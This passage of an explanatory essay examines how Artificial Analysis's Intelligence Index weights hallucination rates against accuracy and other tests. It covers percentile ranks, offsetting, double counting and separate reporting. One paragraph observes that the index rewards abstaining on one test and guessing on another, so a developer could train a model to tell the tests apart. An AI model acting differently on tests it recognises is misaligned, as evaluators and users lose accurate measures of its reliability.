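4. The final figure is a percentile rank from 1 to 100 among all the models tested.

Artificial Analysis describes the benchmark as measuring how models communicate "rather than whether they are correct". One of its dimensions, described as "Truthful, acknowledges uncertainty, non-sycophantic", could therefore easily be mistaken for a hallucination measure. A model that sounds candid and hedges carefully could rank high on this dimension while getting many facts wrong, and inventing a plausible source might not lower a model's score.

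The percentile ranks also make the results hard to interpret over time. If ten models that are more candid enter the benchmark, an older model's rank will fall even though its replies haven't changed. An accuracy or hallucination rate doesn't depend on which other models were tested. Ranks also hide how much models differ, so two models at the 40th and 60th percentiles may behave almost identically if most models have similar ratings.

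The Intelligence Index doesn't include HealthBench or AA-PersonalityBench. They would be poor substitutes for the index's non-hallucination rate, because neither measures how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one.

### Unrelated strengths can offset hallucinations

In a weighted average, a better coding score can offset a higher hallucination rate. A 10-point improvement on FrontierCode 2.0 adds 1.5 points to version 5.0.1 of the index, enough to offset a 30-point rise in the hallucination rate. Someone who uses a model only to answer questions about company policy would get more wrong answers and no benefit from the better coding.

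Two models with similar totals can have very different hallucination rates. Google's other large model, Gemini 4 Argon, has 50 points on version 5.0 in Google DeepMind's table, and Fable has 49. Argon's hallucination rate was 4 percent, the lowest Artificial Analysis had measured in early November, compared with about 69 percent for Fable. This difference gives Argon a 3.2-point advantage, most of which Fable offsets with higher accuracy and better results on other tests.

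A model with a hallucination rate of 100 percent scores only 5 points lower on the Artificial Analysis index than one that never gives a wrong answer. When Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with 61 points, The Decoder reported that its hallucination rate had risen to 50 percent because it answered more often when unsure. The hallucination rate had a weight of 4 percent at the time, so this lowered the model's score by 2 points. A 10-point change in the hallucination rate now moves the index by half a point, which can fall within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis estimated that margin at less than 1 percent for version 4.0, according to VentureBeat.

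The case for letting good results elsewhere offset a high hallucination rate is that an index of general ability should reflect many abilities, and a model that never invents anything may still be useless. A cutoff for the hallucination rate would be arbitrary, since almost every model gives some wrong answers on questions this hard. If the limit were 50 percent, a model at 49 percent could keep its full score while one at 51 percent lost all of it. Offsetting is reasonable for a broad ranking, but the total then isn't evidence that a model is safe to rely on for facts.

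The 5 percent weight also understates how much false statements affect the index, because other tests penalise them too. In GDP.pdf, an answer must meet every criterion to pass, and a wrong figure can fail one. AA-Briefcase graders must reject items that are materially wrong or unsupported. Neither test distinguishes an invented figure from a misread one or an omission, so the total share of the index that depends on hallucination cannot be determined.

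### Counting the same answers twice

Accuracy and the hallucination rate are calculated from the same 3,000 answers, so one improvement can affect both. If Fable corrected one wrong answer in every 100, it would gain 0.10 points through accuracy and 0.05 through its hallucination rate. Counting the correction twice is partly deliberate, because it both adds a right answer and removes a wrong one. It becomes a problem when readers treat the two results as independent evidence that a model has improved.

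HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10 percent in the index, also tests knowledge in half of its 1,000 difficult academic questions. It scores only whether the answer is right, so an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer. The model is also prompted for its confidence, but its reply doesn't affect the score. The index therefore rewards caution in one test and guessing in another, so a developer who wanted the highest total would train the model to distinguish the two tests.

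The overlap is larger among the specialised indexes that Artificial Analysis publishes for finance, strategy, law, healthcare, engineering and economics. All six include AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase. Leading all six is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability than leading six independent indexes would be, and averaging the six scores would count those two tests six times.

Adding the net score to the index would make the overlap worse, because the net score is calculated from the same right and wrong answers. A publisher that wants a penalty for guessing can use either the net score alone or accuracy plus a separate hallucination measure. Using both would make the effective penalty hard to work out.

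### Who should set the weights

A publisher such as Artificial Analysis fixes one set of weights for every model, so developers can't choose the weights that suit their latest release. But the publisher doesn't know how much a wrong answer would harm a particular reader.

Experts in a field are better placed to judge how much harm such errors do. Harvey's preference studies ask experts which of two answers they prefer, which may undervalue errors that the experts miss. HealthBench uses criteria that physicians write in advance, which cover hidden errors better, but only those the physicians think of. Harvey also sells the kind of product that its benchmark tests, so it helps that an outside firm runs the evaluation.

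Users who have the underlying figures can set their own weights. A clinic might first exclude any model that gives more than 10 wrong answers per 100 on AA-Omniscience, then choose the remaining model with the best results on medical tasks. It would reject Fable, with 22 wrong answers, and keep Carbon, with five. The clinic would still need to test Carbon on its own questions.

Publishers could show whether a ranking stays the same under reasonable changes in the weights. Carbon's lead over Fable on AA-Omniscience is robust, since reversing it would require giving accuracy six times the weight of the non-hallucination rate. The order of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 reverses once accuracy has about 2.7 times the weight. That ranking is less reliable, because people could reasonably choose a ratio on either side of 2.7.

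Scores also stop being comparable over time when the weights or tests change. Top models scored 73 on version 3.0 and no more than 50 on version 4.0, according to VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June 2026, while its successor scored 38 to 50 in November, depending on the setting, after the tests had become harder. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, therefore records the version and date with every score and warns that differences between versions may come from the tests as well as from the models.

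### Reporting the measures separately

Reporting each measure separately avoids having to choose weights. Artificial Analysis already publishes accuracy, the hallucination rate and the net score on a separate page. Its medical test MLCR-AA, which asks questions about long patient records, shows accuracy and completeness beside the pass rate. A response passes only if most of the judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record, and readers can use the separate figures to see which requirement a model fails to meet.

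Category scores are a weaker substitute. VentureBeat suggests that companies with specific needs look at these instead of the total, and Raschka's gallery lists them for each model. Mistral Large 4, for example, has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. These scores help someone choosing a model for office tasks, but they don't show the hallucination rate separately. It has a weight of 20 percent in the "General" category, where accuracy and HLE-Diamond have 40 percent each.

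| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 30% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 90% |
| HLE-Diamond | 20% | 30% |
| General category score | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong answers per 100 AA-Omniscience questions | 28 | About 50 |

Even when separate figures are available, people tend to repeat the total. In its own headline for Gemini 4 Neon, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a small gain in intelligence over Carbon and a cost per task about 17 percent lower, but gives no figure for hallucination. A long list of results also lets developers pick the ones that favour their model.

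The Decoder's summary of Claude Opus 5 avoided both problems by giving the total and the hallucination rate together. Two numbers fit in a headline or a comparison table. For most readers, it would be better to pair the total with the number of wrong answers per 100 questions than with the hallucination rate.
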